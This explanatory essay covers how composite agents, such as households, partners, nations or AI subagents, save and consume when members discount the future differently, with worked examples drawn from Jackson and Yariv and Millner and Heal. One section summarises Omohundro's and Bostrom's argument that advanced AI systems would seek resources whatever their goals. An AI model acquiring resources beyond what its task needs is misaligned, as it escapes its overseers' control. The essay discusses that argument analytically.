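# How a composite agent invests when its members discount the future at different rates

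## Discount rates, composite agents and the choice between investing and consuming

A composite agent is an agent whose choices come from several members, each with its own preferences. Examples include a family deciding how much to save, business partners splitting their profits between payouts and new equipment, a community deciding how fast to use up a natural resource it owns, and a country drawing on a sovereign wealth fund. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) uses all of these examples. A single person who wants both to rest and to finish a job is also a composite agent, and so is a machine with two goals. Writers on AI alignment call the members subagents.

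The members of a composite agent often depend on a stock of resources that grows if they leave it alone and shrinks if they consume it. When some members care more about the future than others, they disagree about how fast to consume it. This raises the questions of whether the composite will stick to its plans from one year to the next, and whether the members who care most about the future will end up determining what it saves and spends. The answers depend on arrangements such as whether the members consume together or separately, and whether they settle their shares once or renegotiate them every day.

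### Exponential discounting

Economists usually describe concern for the future with a discount factor, written β, which is a number between 0 and 1. A member with factor β values a unit of utility one period away at β, a unit two periods away at β², and so on. If the member consumes c₀ now, c₁ next period and c₂ after that, the whole stream is worth

U = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

where the function u converts an amount of consumption into utility. This is exponential discounting, and its mark is that every further period of delay costs the same proportion of value. The discount rate expresses the same attitude as a speed. It equals 1/β − 1, so a patient member has a high factor and a low rate.

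If one member has a discount factor of 0.95 and another has a factor of 0.70, their discount rates are about 5% and 43% per period. The patient member values a unit of utility ten periods from now at about 60% of a unit today, while the impatient member values it at less than 3%.

People differ considerably in patience. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured the patience of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Each respondent made five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months. Each answer determined the next offer, to narrow down the point at which the respondent was indifferent between the two payments. The index of patience combined these choices, weighted at 71%, with respondents' ratings of their own willingness to wait. Differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation in the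 index, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the other 86.5%. Random error in people's answers inflates the within-country share, but the result still suggests that a household or committee will seldom consist of equally patient people.

The index does not translate directly into discount factors. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021), an economics survey, cites actual rates from work by Wang and colleagues on about 7,000 students in 53 countries. The median country had an annual discount rate of 100%, equivalent to a factor of 0.5. Australia had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Bosnia and Herzegovina the highest, at 1,567%. If a period is a year, even the member with a factor of 0.70 is more patient than the median country in that sample. Rates this high probably reflect more than a low regard for the future, since a student who is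 short of cash or doubts that the later payment will arrive will also take the money now. A recent review, *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026), found broadly similar patterns across the available data sets, along with some systematic differences between methods of measurement. It is well established that people's discount rates differ widely, but the exact rates are much less well established.

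### Welfare weights, and what the members share

To say what a composite wants, one needs a rule for combining its members. The commonest rule adds up their utilities after multiplying each by a welfare weight:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. If one member has a weight of one, that member is a dictator. A weighted sum is attractive partly because it respects the Pareto principle, which requires the composite to prefer one plan to another if every member does. Pakhnin treats this as the reasonable minimum requirement for a collective objective, which seems right, at least when only the members are affected.

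It matters a great deal whether the members' consumption is private or shared. With private consumption, each member has a separate stream and only the total must fit within the available resources, while with shared consumption everyone has the same stream. Pakhnin contrasts a village meadow with a fishing ground. The villagers can fence the meadow into plots and let each family decide how heavily to graze its own, depending on how patient it is. Fish swim across any boundary, so the village needs a single harvest rate. The Earth's climate presents the same difficulty on a larger scale.

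When members consume privately, the impatient ones can take more early on and the patient ones more later, and both may be happier than with equal portions throughout. The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that, if this goes on long enough, the most patient members end up owning everything. Members who share one stream of consumption cannot make this trade, because they all get the same thing in each period.

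### Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity

Three properties of an agent's preferences are easy to run together, and writers have often done so.

- **Time consistency.** A plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps come due.
- **Time invariance.** The agent ranks futures by the same rule whatever the date.
- **Stationarity.** Judged from one date, the ranking of two streams does not change when both are delayed equally.

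A small choice is enough to tell them apart. Offer an agent either 2 units of utility on one day or 3 units on the day after, and put the offer in three ways:

- Question A, on Monday: 2 units today or 3 on Tuesday?
- Question B, also on Monday: 2 units on Tuesday or 3 on Wednesday?
- Question C, on Tuesday: 2 units today or 3 on Wednesday?

Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B, which are asked on the same day and differ only in the delay. Time invariance requires the same answer to A and C, which ask the same thing on different days. Time consistency requires the same answer to B and C, which concern the same payments. The table shows three agents, adapted from examples in Pakhnin, each with exactly one of these properties. Each agent multiplies its utility today, tomorrow and the day after by the weights shown.

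| Weights on Monday | Weights on Tuesday | A | B | C | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.45, 0.405 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | sooner | later | later | time consistency |
| 1, 0.45, 0.405 | 1, 0.45, 0.405 | sooner | later | sooner | time invariance |
| 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | later | later | sooner | stationarity |

The time-consistent agent has a burst of impatience on Monday that is over by Tuesday. On Monday it already weighs Tuesday against Wednesday as it will on Tuesday, so it never abandons a plan. The time-invariant agent has the same burst every day. On Monday it plans to wait for the 3 units, but on Tuesday it takes the 2. Economists call this present bias, meaning greater impatience about delays that start now than about equal delays that start later. The stationary agent has no present bias, since it discounts at a steady rate on any given day, but it also breaks its plan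 because the rate changes overnight.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved that any two of the properties imply the third. The table suggests why. If A matches B and A matches C, then B must match C, and the same goes for the other pairings. The full proof applies this reasoning to every pair of payments and every date. Suppose an agent is stationary and time invariant, and is indifferent today between x in one day and y in two days. By time invariance, the agent tomorrow will be indifferent between x one day from then and y two days from then. By stationarity, it will still be indifferent if both payments move a day earlier, back to their original dates. So the agent is indifferent between the same two dated payments today and tomorrow, as time consistency requires. The other two parts of the proof make the same substitutions in a different order. Millner and Heal point out that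 the result also holds for whole streams of consumption.

The distinction also matters in practice. Halevy put versions of the three questions to students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between $10 or $100 at one date and a slightly different sum a week later. They answered again after four or five weeks. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the students who reversed their choices also had stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain why that half changed their minds.

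An exponential discounter with a fixed factor has all three properties, so when a composite of such members overturns its own plans, the cause is how it combines them. In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro similarly traced much of the irrationality of agents with many components to conflict between "two or more local rationalities" (Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*). For differences in patience, Jackson and Yariv proved that a composite which respects unanimity and applies one unchanging rule can be time consistent only if a single discount factor governs it.

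### Free gains and costly gains

A well-known argument suggests that members who disagree about how to use resources would still agree on accumulating them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would show certain common tendencies whatever their goals. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argued that most goals require resources and that more resources usually allow a better outcome. Even a robot whose only goal is to win at chess could use more computing power, and money for books and tutors. It would also prefer to get these resources sooner, because it could then use them for longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals (Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*).

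*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical model of an agent in a universe divided into regions, where actions can use up or produce resources. A "free lunch" yields resources from a region without needing any from outside. A "cheap lunch" uses resources at first but later returns them, as when solar panels return the energy that went into making them. The paper proves that an agent with no interest in a region will still extract resources from it, provided that using the resources needed to do so does not interfere with its other plans and that the resources it gains let it do better elsewhere than it could without them.

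The model leaves out any disadvantage of waiting. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, so a panel that takes a hundred steps to produce as much as was used to build it is as good as one that takes two, as long as both do so before the end. For members who consume along the way and discount the future, however, it matters whether a gain requires them to give something up.

Some gains add to the stock without anyone consuming less at any date. Every member accepts such a gain, since they could all consume as much as before and have something left over. By the Pareto principle, the composite agent accepts it too, although the members may later disagree about how to spend it. Other gains require consuming less now in return for more later, and whether to accept them depends on patience.

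Suppose the members can give up 1 unit of utility now and receive 2 units five periods later. The member with a discount factor of 0.95 values the return at 2 × 0.95⁵, or 1.55, and accepts. The member with a factor of 0.70 values it at 2 × 0.70⁵, or 0.34, and refuses. A member needs a factor above about 0.87 to accept, and the impatient member would need a return of roughly 6 units. If the two share the sacrifice and the return, a composite that adds up their weighted utilities will accept only if the patient member's welfare weight is above about 0.55. With equal weights, it narrowly refuses.

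These two members can disagree about acquiring resources even if they share the same final goals and differ only in their discount rates. The convergence argument concerns differences in goals, so it does not settle their dispute. Bostrom partly allows for this. He lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a powerful agent might leave a technology undeveloped, and he notes that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may not find it worthwhile to invest.

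He also points out, however, that an exponential discounter need not eventually stop expanding. Resources in the far future are worth almost nothing to it today, but the sacrifices needed to acquire them also lie in the far future, and the agent discounts those just as heavily. Similarly, if we postpone both the sacrifice and the return in the small bargain above by ten periods, the patient member still accepts and the impatient one still refuses. The limit on investment comes from the wait between sacrifice and return, weighed against the size of the return.

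### A stock of 100 and two members

A single numerical example allows different kinds of composite to be compared. Two members, with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.70, share a stock that starts at 100. In each period they consume some of it, and the rest grows by 20% before the next period. The periods continue forever. Utility is the natural logarithm of consumption, so doubling consumption adds the same utility for a poor member as for a rich one.

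Consider first a member who controls the whole stock alone. If this member gives up a sliver of consumption ε in the first period, the sacrifice costs ε/c₀ in utility. The sliver grows to 1.2ε and adds 1.2ε/c₁ to utility in the next period, which the member values today at β times that. On the best possible plan no such shift can help in either direction, so the cost must equal the benefit:

c₁ = 1.2β × c₀

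The same relation holds between any two neighbouring periods, and consumption in period t is therefore (1.2β)ᵗ × c₀. To pay for it, the member must set aside that amount divided by 1.2ᵗ from the initial stock, which comes to βᵗ × c₀. All the amounts set aside have to add up to 100:

c₀ × (1 + β + β² + …) = c₀ / (1 − β) = 100

So the member consumes the fraction 1 − β of the stock. In the next period only the size of the stock has changed, and the member again consumes the fraction 1 − β. In a three-period version without growth, Pakhnin finds initial consumption of k₀/(1 + β + β²), where k₀ is the initial stock. With an infinite horizon the denominator becomes 1/(1 − β), which gives the same rule. The growth rate does not affect the fraction consumed. Faster growth makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the member richer and so more inclined to consume, and with logarithmic utility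 these effects cancel exactly.

The patient member consumes 5% of the stock each period. The remaining 95% grows by 20%, so the stock rises by 14%. The impatient member consumes 30%, and the remaining 70% also grows by 20%, so the stock shrinks by 16%.

| Period | Stock (patient member alone) | Consumption | Stock (impatient member alone) | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
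| 1 | 114 | 5.7 | 84 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 192.5 | 9.6 | 41.8 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 219.5 | 11.0 | 35.1 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 370.7 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 5.2 |

The patient plan provides less consumption than the impatient one from period 0 to period 5, and more in every period after that. The stock would stay level if the members consumed one-sixth of it each period, which is what a member with a discount factor of about 0.83 would choose. That factor corresponds to a discount rate of 20%, the same as the growth rate. Members with a lower discount rate want the stock to grow, and those with a higher one want to run it down.

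It is also possible to work out how much each member minds the other's policy when consumption is shared. If the composite always consumes a fraction s of the stock, a member's discounted utility, multiplied by 1 − β to put it on a per-period scale, is

ln(100s) + [β / (1 − β)] × ln(1.2 × (1 − s))

For the patient member, this comes to 4.10 under the patient policy and 0.09 under the impatient one. For the impatient member, the figures are 1.92 and 2.99. The impatient member would give up about 66 of the initial stock of 100 for the right to set the rate of consumption on the rest, and the patient member would give up about 98. The patient member has far more at stake because the gap between the two policies widens every period, and the impatient member gives little weight to the distant periods, when the gap is largest.

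## A household that adds up its members' utilities afresh each day

Members with different discount rates can settle their dispute by choosing the plan with the highest weighted sum of their utilities. If they repeat this every day with the same welfare weights, the household respects the Pareto principle and always applies the same rule. But it also abandons its own earlier plans, even though no member changes their mind.

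### Constantine and Patience

Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (working paper 2011, published in a journal in 2015) illustrates the problem with a household of two. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has a factor of 0.8. They share whatever they consume and get the same utility from it, and the household gives their utilities equal weight. Suppose they can have either 10 units of utility each today or 15 units each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 20 in total and tomorrow's is worth 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5, so the household takes the 10 units each today.

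If both options come a day later, the smaller one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the larger one is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the household prefers to wait for the larger one. The same is true for every longer postponement. But when the day arrives, the totals are again 20 and 19.5, and the household takes the 10 units.

Constantine values 15 units a day later at only 7.5, so he always prefers the earlier 10 units. Patience values them at 12, so she always prefers to wait. The household reverses its choice because the amounts at stake for each member change as the day approaches. Ten days ahead, the 10 units are worth about 0.01 to Constantine and 1.07 to Patience, so the total depends almost entirely on her preference. On the day itself they are worth 10 to each, and the 2.5 he would lose by waiting outweighs the 2 she would gain.

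The same pattern appears in the factor the household applies to each successive day of delay. Between today and tomorrow it is 0.65, the average of the two members' factors. Between tomorrow and the day after it is 0.68, between the fifth day and the sixth it is 0.77, and it approaches Patience's 0.8 for days further in the future. Anyone with a factor above two-thirds would wait a day for 15 units rather than take 10, and the household's factor first exceeds two-thirds on the second day of delay.

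### Why adding up exponentials produces present bias

The reversal does not depend on these particular numbers. A household with welfare weights w₁ and w₂ multiplies utility t periods ahead by

D(t) = w₁β₁ᵗ + w₂β₂ᵗ

and its factor for the delay between t and t + 1 is D(t + 1)/D(t). This factor rises with t if D(t) × D(t + 2) is greater than D(t + 1)². Multiplying out gives

D(t) × D(t + 2) − D(t + 1)² = w₁w₂(β₁β₂)ᵗ(β₁ − β₂)²

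The right-hand side is positive whenever both weights are positive and the discount factors differ, so the household is always present-biased under those conditions. Jackson and Yariv prove this for any number of members with the same utility function, as long as at least two with different discount factors have positive weights. They also report a laboratory experiment in which most subjects who chose for such groups showed the same bias.

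If the members are themselves present-biased, the household is too. In *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) consider members whose impatience falls with delay and who can be ranked by how sharply it falls. They prove that if the members' discount functions differ, the group's impatience falls more sharply than that of its least biased member.

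Some familiar formulas for present bias come directly out of this kind of averaging. Suppose a large population has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same weight. The average of βᵗ over that range is

∫₀¹ βᵗ dβ = 1/(1 + t)

so the population values utility one period ahead at a half, two periods ahead at a third, and so on. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists often use to describe the choices of individuals. The first period of delay halves the value of a reward, but the delay from the tenth period to the eleventh takes off only a twelfth. If instead there are just two members, and one of them cares only about the present, the household's valuation drops sharply after the current period and then declines exponentially. Economists call that pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

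Jackson and Yariv show that the household cannot avoid the bias by choosing its valuations of future periods directly, without adding up anyone's utility. Suppose the members have the same utility function, with no upper or lower limit, and the household uses it too, multiplying each period's utility by a number it chooses. If the household never goes against a unanimous preference, those numbers must be a weighted sum of the members' discount factors raised to the appropriate powers. So the household either follows a single discount factor or is present-biased.

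### The theorem

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers a much wider range of rules. It says that if the members have different discount factors, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time consistent must discount at exactly the rate of one of the members. Provided that members with the same discount factor also have the same tastes, it must match that member's preferences entirely. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

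- Each member discounts exponentially and has a smooth utility function that rises with consumption. These functions may differ from member to member.
- The members all evaluate the same stream of consumption.
- The household ranks streams by a smooth collective utility function.
- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the household.
- The household's ranking of two streams does not change when the same period of consumption comes before both of them, and it does not depend on what happens in periods where the two streams are identical.

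Jackson and Yariv call the last condition time consistency, although it is closer to what the previous section called stationarity. The two conditions are equivalent for a household that uses the same rule every day. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem simply assumes that the rule never changes.

The proof starts from a result that the economist Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960. It implies that a household meeting these conditions must itself be an exponential discounter, with some factor δ. Suppose that δ is not the factor of any member. Jackson and Yariv then construct a change that every member wants and the household refuses. It adds 1 unit of utility today, removes 2/δ tomorrow and adds 1/δ² the day after. A member with factor β values this change at

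1 − 2β/δ + β²/δ² = (1 − β/δ)²

which is positive for every member, since none of them has β equal to δ. For the household it is exactly zero. If we now make the gain today very slightly smaller, every member still wants the change but the household is against it, which violates unanimity.

Constantine and Patience might, for instance, agree to discount at their average factor of 0.65. They are then offered 42 extra units of utility today and 100 the day after tomorrow if they give up 130 units tomorrow. Constantine values this at 42 − 65 + 25 = 2, and Patience values it at 42 − 104 + 64 = 2, so both would accept. At a factor of 0.65 the offer is worth 42 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −0.25, so the household refuses. Constantine likes the offer because it brings utility forward to today, and Patience likes it because so much arrives on the last day. The average factor gives tomorrow's loss more weight,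 relative to the gains on the other two days, than either member does.

The rest of the proof shows that the household must also share the tastes of the member whose discount factor it uses. Otherwise, a similar rearrangement over at least five periods would again please every member but displease the household.

The construction needs three periods. If there are only two, or if every option is a single payment on a single date, the members can use their average factor without ever going against a unanimous preference. With a factor of 0.65, Constantine and Patience would always choose 10 units over 15 a day later, and would never reverse themselves. The average factor can go against a unanimous preference when they compare whole streams of payments, as any household does when it decides how much to save.

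The theorem uses "dictator" in a weak sense. In Kenneth Arrow's theorem about social choice, a dictator is someone whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants. In Jackson and Yariv's theorem, a dictator is whichever member's preferences the household's choices happen to match, given the members it has. Suppose a household of three always adopts the preferences of its member with the middle discount factor. Pakhnin points out that this would count as dictatorship under Jackson and Yariv's definition but not Arrow's, because a different person could be in the middle if the members' preferences changed. The theorem therefore allows procedures that most people would consider fair, but it rules out a compromise between different degrees of patience.

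Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Martin Feldstein in 1964 had already noted how hard it was to derive a single, constant discount rate for a society whose members have different ones. Zuber (2011), in *The Aggregation of Preferences*, proved a closely related theorem for members who may each have their own stream of consumption. If a composite respects the Pareto principle, ignores the past and is time consistent, it must add up its members' utilities, and its preferences can be stationary only if all the members have the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv extended the impossibility to members who have to share a stream, which is harder to prove because there are far fewer alternatives from which to construct a counterexample. They also found that majority voting over streams leads to cycles.

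Unanimity is the assumption most open to dispute. A day after accepting the offer of 42 units, Constantine and Patience would both want to cancel it, because they would have had the 42 units and would face a loss of 130 followed by a gain of 100. Pakhnin describes how Feng and Ke (2018) weaken unanimity by requiring a planner to defer to the members only if they would agree at every later date as well as today. Under this condition a planner can use a constant discount factor without ignoring anyone, provided that the factor is higher than the least patient member's. Feng and Ke had successive generations in mind, where tomorrow's members are different people with an obvious claim to be heard. The case for weakening unanimity is less strong for a household, since Constantine and Patience knew today how they would feel tomorrow and wanted the exchange anyway.

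### The stock of 100

Now return to the members with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.70, who have a stock of 100 that grows by 20% per period. Suppose that they share all their consumption and have equal welfare weights. The household multiplies utility t periods ahead by

D(t) = ½ × 0.95ᵗ + ½ × 0.70ᵗ

Like a single member, the household sets aside D(t) × c₀ of the initial stock for period t, and these amounts must add up to 100. The D(t) sum to ½ × 20 + ½ × 3.33, or 11.67, so the household consumes 100/11.67 = 8.6 in the first period.

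The household sets aside 0.825 × 8.57 = 7.07 for the next period, which will grow to 8.5 by then, or 7.7% of the 109.7 then in the stock. But when that period comes, the household works out its plan again with the same weights. It faces the same problem with a slightly larger stock, so it again consumes 8.6% of the stock, or 9.4. The table compares the original plan with what the household does.

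| Period | Planned share of stock | Planned stock | Actual stock | Planned consumption | Actual consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 100 | 100 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 109.7 | 109.7 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 171.0 | 159.0 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 5.2% | 320.3 | 252.7 | 16.6 | 21.7 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 1,178 | 639 | 59.0 | 54.7 |

In the original plan, the share consumed falls towards 5%, which the patient member would choose alone, because only that member's utility has any appreciable weight in the distant future. But the household never carries out the later part of any plan. Every period it consumes 8.6% and plans to consume a smaller share from the next period on. A single member with a discount factor of 0.914 would consume the same share. The patient member never gains control, and the stock grows by 9.7% per period for ever, compared with 14% if the patient member had sole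 control.

Still, the patient member does rather well. On the per-period scale of the previous section, the household's behaviour is worth 3.91 to the patient member, who would get 4.10 from their own favourite policy and 0.09 from the impatient member's. It is worth 2.36 to the impatient member, who would get 2.99 from their own favourite policy and 1.92 from the patient member's. The patient member needs a weight of only 0.16 for the stock to grow.

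Much of this advantage comes from the scale used to add up utilities. One unit of utility in every period adds up to 20 for the patient member but only 3.33 for the impatient one. As Jackson and Yariv note, adding up such totals gives patient members more influence than adding up per-period averages would. If we first convert both members' totals to a per-period scale and then weight them equally, the household consumes 17.5% of the stock, halfway between the members' own choices of 5% and 30%. The stock then shrinks by 1% per period. Equal weights can therefore produce slow decline or rapid growth, depending on the scale, and the theory of discounting doesn't determine which scale is fair. The rest of this example uses the unscaled totals.

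Someone who saw only this household's consumption could not tell that it kept abandoning its plans. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, trace this point to Robert Barro, who showed in 1999 that an agent with logarithmic utility who keeps revising its plans can look exactly like an exponential discounter. They find that the resemblance also holds for some other utility functions if the rate of return is constant, but generally fails if the rate changes over time.

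The household resembles a true exponential discounter with a factor of 0.914 only in how fast it runs down or builds up the stock. It would respond differently to an offer like the one to Constantine and Patience. Since neither member has a factor of 0.914, both would welcome some rearrangements of consumption that the exponential discounter would turn down. The household would accept them, because a weighted sum of the members' utilities rises when both utilities rise.

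### A household that foresees its own reversals

So far the household has been naive, meaning that it expects to keep to each plan it makes. A sophisticated household knows that it will recalculate tomorrow, and takes this into account when choosing today's consumption. The economist Robert Strotz called this strategy consistent planning in 1955. Robert Pollak found in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents with logarithmic utility consume the same amounts.

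In the running example, the reason is easy to see. Whatever share of the stock the household consumes in later periods, leaving it 1% more stock will raise its consumption by 1% in every one of them. With logarithmic utility, a 1% increase is worth the same whether consumption is high or low. If the household consumes a share s today, its total is therefore

ln(s) + 10.67 × ln(1 − s) + a constant

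where 10.67 is the sum of D(t) over all future periods. The shares that it expects to consume later affect only the constant. Both kinds of household choose s so that 1/s = 10.67/(1 − s), which gives 8.6%. The naive household is mistaken about its future and the sophisticated one is not, but the mistake makes no difference to what it does.

With other utility functions it does make a difference. Economists often use the family

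u(c) = c^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ)

where a higher θ means a greater reluctance to let consumption vary from one period to another, and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, study agents with a finite life and any pattern of discounting. They prove that when the two types behave differently, the sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if θ is below 1.

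A household that foresees its own extravagance has a reason to save more now, because it expects its future self to consume too much too early and leave less for later periods. It also has a reason to save less, because it expects its future self to use any savings badly. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel out. Groneck and colleagues consider this common explanation incomplete, because the discounting that causes the inconsistency also changes how much a naive agent saves. Their proof directly compares the household that has foresight with the naive agent, and the result does not depend on whether they are biased towards the present or the future.

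The difference can be small. With θ = 2, the naive household in the running example consumes 13.7% of the stock each period, while a sophisticated household that expects to consume a constant share in future consumes 13.5%. Groneck and colleagues find that even logarithmic utility does not guarantee that the two types will behave alike when agents face uncertain wages or cannot borrow freely, because the share they consume then depends on their wealth.

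### What a binding plan would be worth

The household cannot avoid its reversals by foreseeing them, but it could by using Strotz's other remedy, which is to bind itself at the outset to the plan it then thinks best. For example, it might put its savings into an account that releases fixed amounts on fixed dates.

In period 0, a household that adds up its members' utilities would give up about 11.5 of its stock of 100 to bind itself to the original plan in the table. The patient member would give up about 15, since that plan builds up a much larger stock. The household would be overruling the impatient member, who would give up about 13 to prevent the commitment because without it the household will consume more in each of the next seventeen periods.

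There are other binding plans that both members prefer to having none. If they bind themselves to a plan that gives the patient member a weight of 0.3 and the impatient one 0.7, the household consumes 12% of the stock in period 0 and 10.6% in period 1, and the share it consumes then falls towards 5%. The impatient member gets more consumption at the start, and the patient member gets a household that actually becomes thrifty later. Compared with consuming 8.6% for ever, the plan is worth about 11% of the initial stock to the patient member and about 6% to the impatient one.

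Because the household recalculates every day with equal weights, it ends up with a stream of consumption that both members would exchange for another. This happens even though no single day's calculation picks a plan when both members prefer another of the plans it compares. The household can do better only if the impatient member accepts in advance that the patient member will eventually set the rate of saving, and if the household cannot reopen the question then.

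## Twins whose shares of an inheritance are set once

A household can keep to its plans without binding itself if it lets its members' welfare weights change from day to day. Millner and Heal make this point in reply to the claim that any compromise between different degrees of patience must lead to reversals. A composite that takes account of two discount factors cannot be stationary, so it must give up either time consistency, as in Jackson and Yariv, or the use of the same rule every day, as in Millner and Heal.

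Exponential discounters have both properties, so the members' own preferences do not favour either choice. Millner and Heal conclude that the decision is an ethical one.

### How the weights have to move

Suppose that the household gives its two members weights w₁ and w₂ today. Let V₁ and V₂ be the utility that each will get from tomorrow onwards, discounted back to tomorrow. If several plans have the same consumption today, the household ranks them by

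w₁β₁V₁ + w₂β₂V₂

Tomorrow it will rank what is left of those plans by

w₁′V₁ + w₂′V₂

where w₁′ and w₂′ are tomorrow's weights. Time consistency requires the two sums to put every pair of plans in the same order. They do so only if both trade one member's utility against the other's at the same rate. If the rates differed, there would be two plans, one a little better for the patient member and the other a little better for the impatient one, that the household would rank one way today and the other way tomorrow. Each member's weight must therefore change in proportion to that member's own discount factor. Rescaling the weights so that they sum to one gives

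w₁′ = w₁β₁ / (w₁β₁ + w₂β₂)

and, after τ periods,

w₁(τ) = w₁(0)β₁^τ / (w₁(0)β₁^τ + w₂(0)β₂^τ)

The same reasoning applies to any number of members.

Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, start with equal weights. On the first day their household takes 10 units each rather than wait a day for 15 each, which it values at 9.75. By the next day Constantine's weight has fallen to 38% and Patience's has risen to 62%. If the household gets the same offer again, it values the 15 units at 10.27 and waits, as it had planned on the first day.

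Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, finds that this rule arises without being imposed from outside when members pool their capital, consume separately, and save and share in a Pareto-optimal way. The weights under which the rest of their plan is optimal at each date then follow Millner and Heal's formula. The group's discount factor from one period to the next is the average of its members' factors, using the current weights. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains artificial agents with rewards, have arrived at the same rule.

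### Ada and Bertha

Millner and Heal defend changing weights with a story about identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who are single, childless and equally wealthy. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. On their sixtieth birthday, they learn that they will inherit the fortune of a distant cousin who died without a will. A planner gives them half each and lets them spend it as they like.

Ten years later, the planner checks on the twins. Ada has led a wild life and spent much more of her money than Bertha has. A time-invariant planner applies the same rule as before to whatever is left. It can't change the good decade Ada has already had, so it makes the twins' holdings equal again by giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada, who spends the money on cars and shoes.

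Suppose the twins have the discount factors from the running example, start with 50 each, and earn 20% a year. After ten years Ada has consumed 77 and has less than 9 left, while Bertha has consumed 48 and has 185. Equalising their holdings would take 88 from Bertha. If she had expected this, she would have had much less reason to save.

Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha, and they offer two justifications. First, people may keep benefiting from past consumption, for example through memories, even though this never shows in their choices about the future. Second, the date of the inheritance may matter morally, in which case a fair division should consider everything the twins have enjoyed since then.

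Both justifications suggest judging the twins by their lifetime utility, counted from the date of the inheritance. Millner and Heal prove that a planner who does this with constant weights makes the same choices as one who considers only future utility and changes the weights by the formula above. So Ada's falling weight need not mean that the planner cares less about her. A planner who considers only future utility and keeps the weights equal is in effect continually raising Ada's lifetime weight relative to Bertha's. With these discount factors, that relative weight would be 21 times as large after ten years as at the start.

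### The oil field

Millner and Heal's second story is about a country that discovers enough oil to provide income for generations. It spends the proceeds on public goods that benefit all its citizens equally. Some citizens are Avaricious and give little weight to later generations, while others are Benevolent and give them a lot. In each period, the citizens alive at the time decide how much to extract.

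A planner could make a time-consistent plan by adding up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live, but the living would have to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter. Millner and Heal think it more likely that the living would compromise between those opinions, and that each new generation would do the same. If the mix of opinions stays the same, each generation follows the same rule. The country then behaves like the household that adds up its members' utilities afresh each day, and every generation hopes in vain that later ones will extract more slowly.

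They describe what would happen and do not claim that it would be right. The stories differ in who is present at the start. Ada was there when the planner divided the inheritance, and she had the use of her share. An Avaricious citizen born fifty years after the oil was discovered never agreed to have less influence and got nothing in return. Many real composites, such as a committee that replaces a few members every year, fall between the two cases.

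### The patient member's growing weight

Now suppose that the household in the running example starts with equal weights and changes them by the formula. It consumes a share of the stock equal to

1 / (20w₁ + 3.33w₂)

where 20 and 3.33 are the values to the patient and impatient members of one unit of utility in every period. The table compares its consumption with what each member would choose alone.

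| Period | Patient member's weight | Share of stock consumed | Consumption | Patient member alone | Impatient member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.6% | 8.6 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 7.7% | 8.5 | 5.7 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 82% | 5.9% | 10.0 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 95% | 5.2% | 16.6 | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 5.0% | 59.0 | 68.7 | 0.9 |

The household now carries out this plan, which it made in period 0 but abandoned when it recalculated with equal weights. The patient member soon has almost complete control, and would eventually get it from any positive starting weight. Even starting at 1%, that member would have more than half the total weight after sixteen periods.

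### Domination or a bargain

In period 10, the impatient member wants to consume 30% of the stock, but the household consumes 5.2%. Whether this amounts to domination depends partly on what that member received earlier.

In periods 0 to 5 the household consumes more than the patient member would choose. From period 6 on it consumes less than it would have under the patient member's own policy, because the early consumption has left a smaller stock. The patient member accepts this in exchange for control, and the impatient member gets the extra consumption early, when it matters most to them. At period 0, the impatient member places less than 3% of their total weight on periods 10 onwards. They would give up about 26% of the initial stock to have this arrangement rather than the patient member's sole control from the start.

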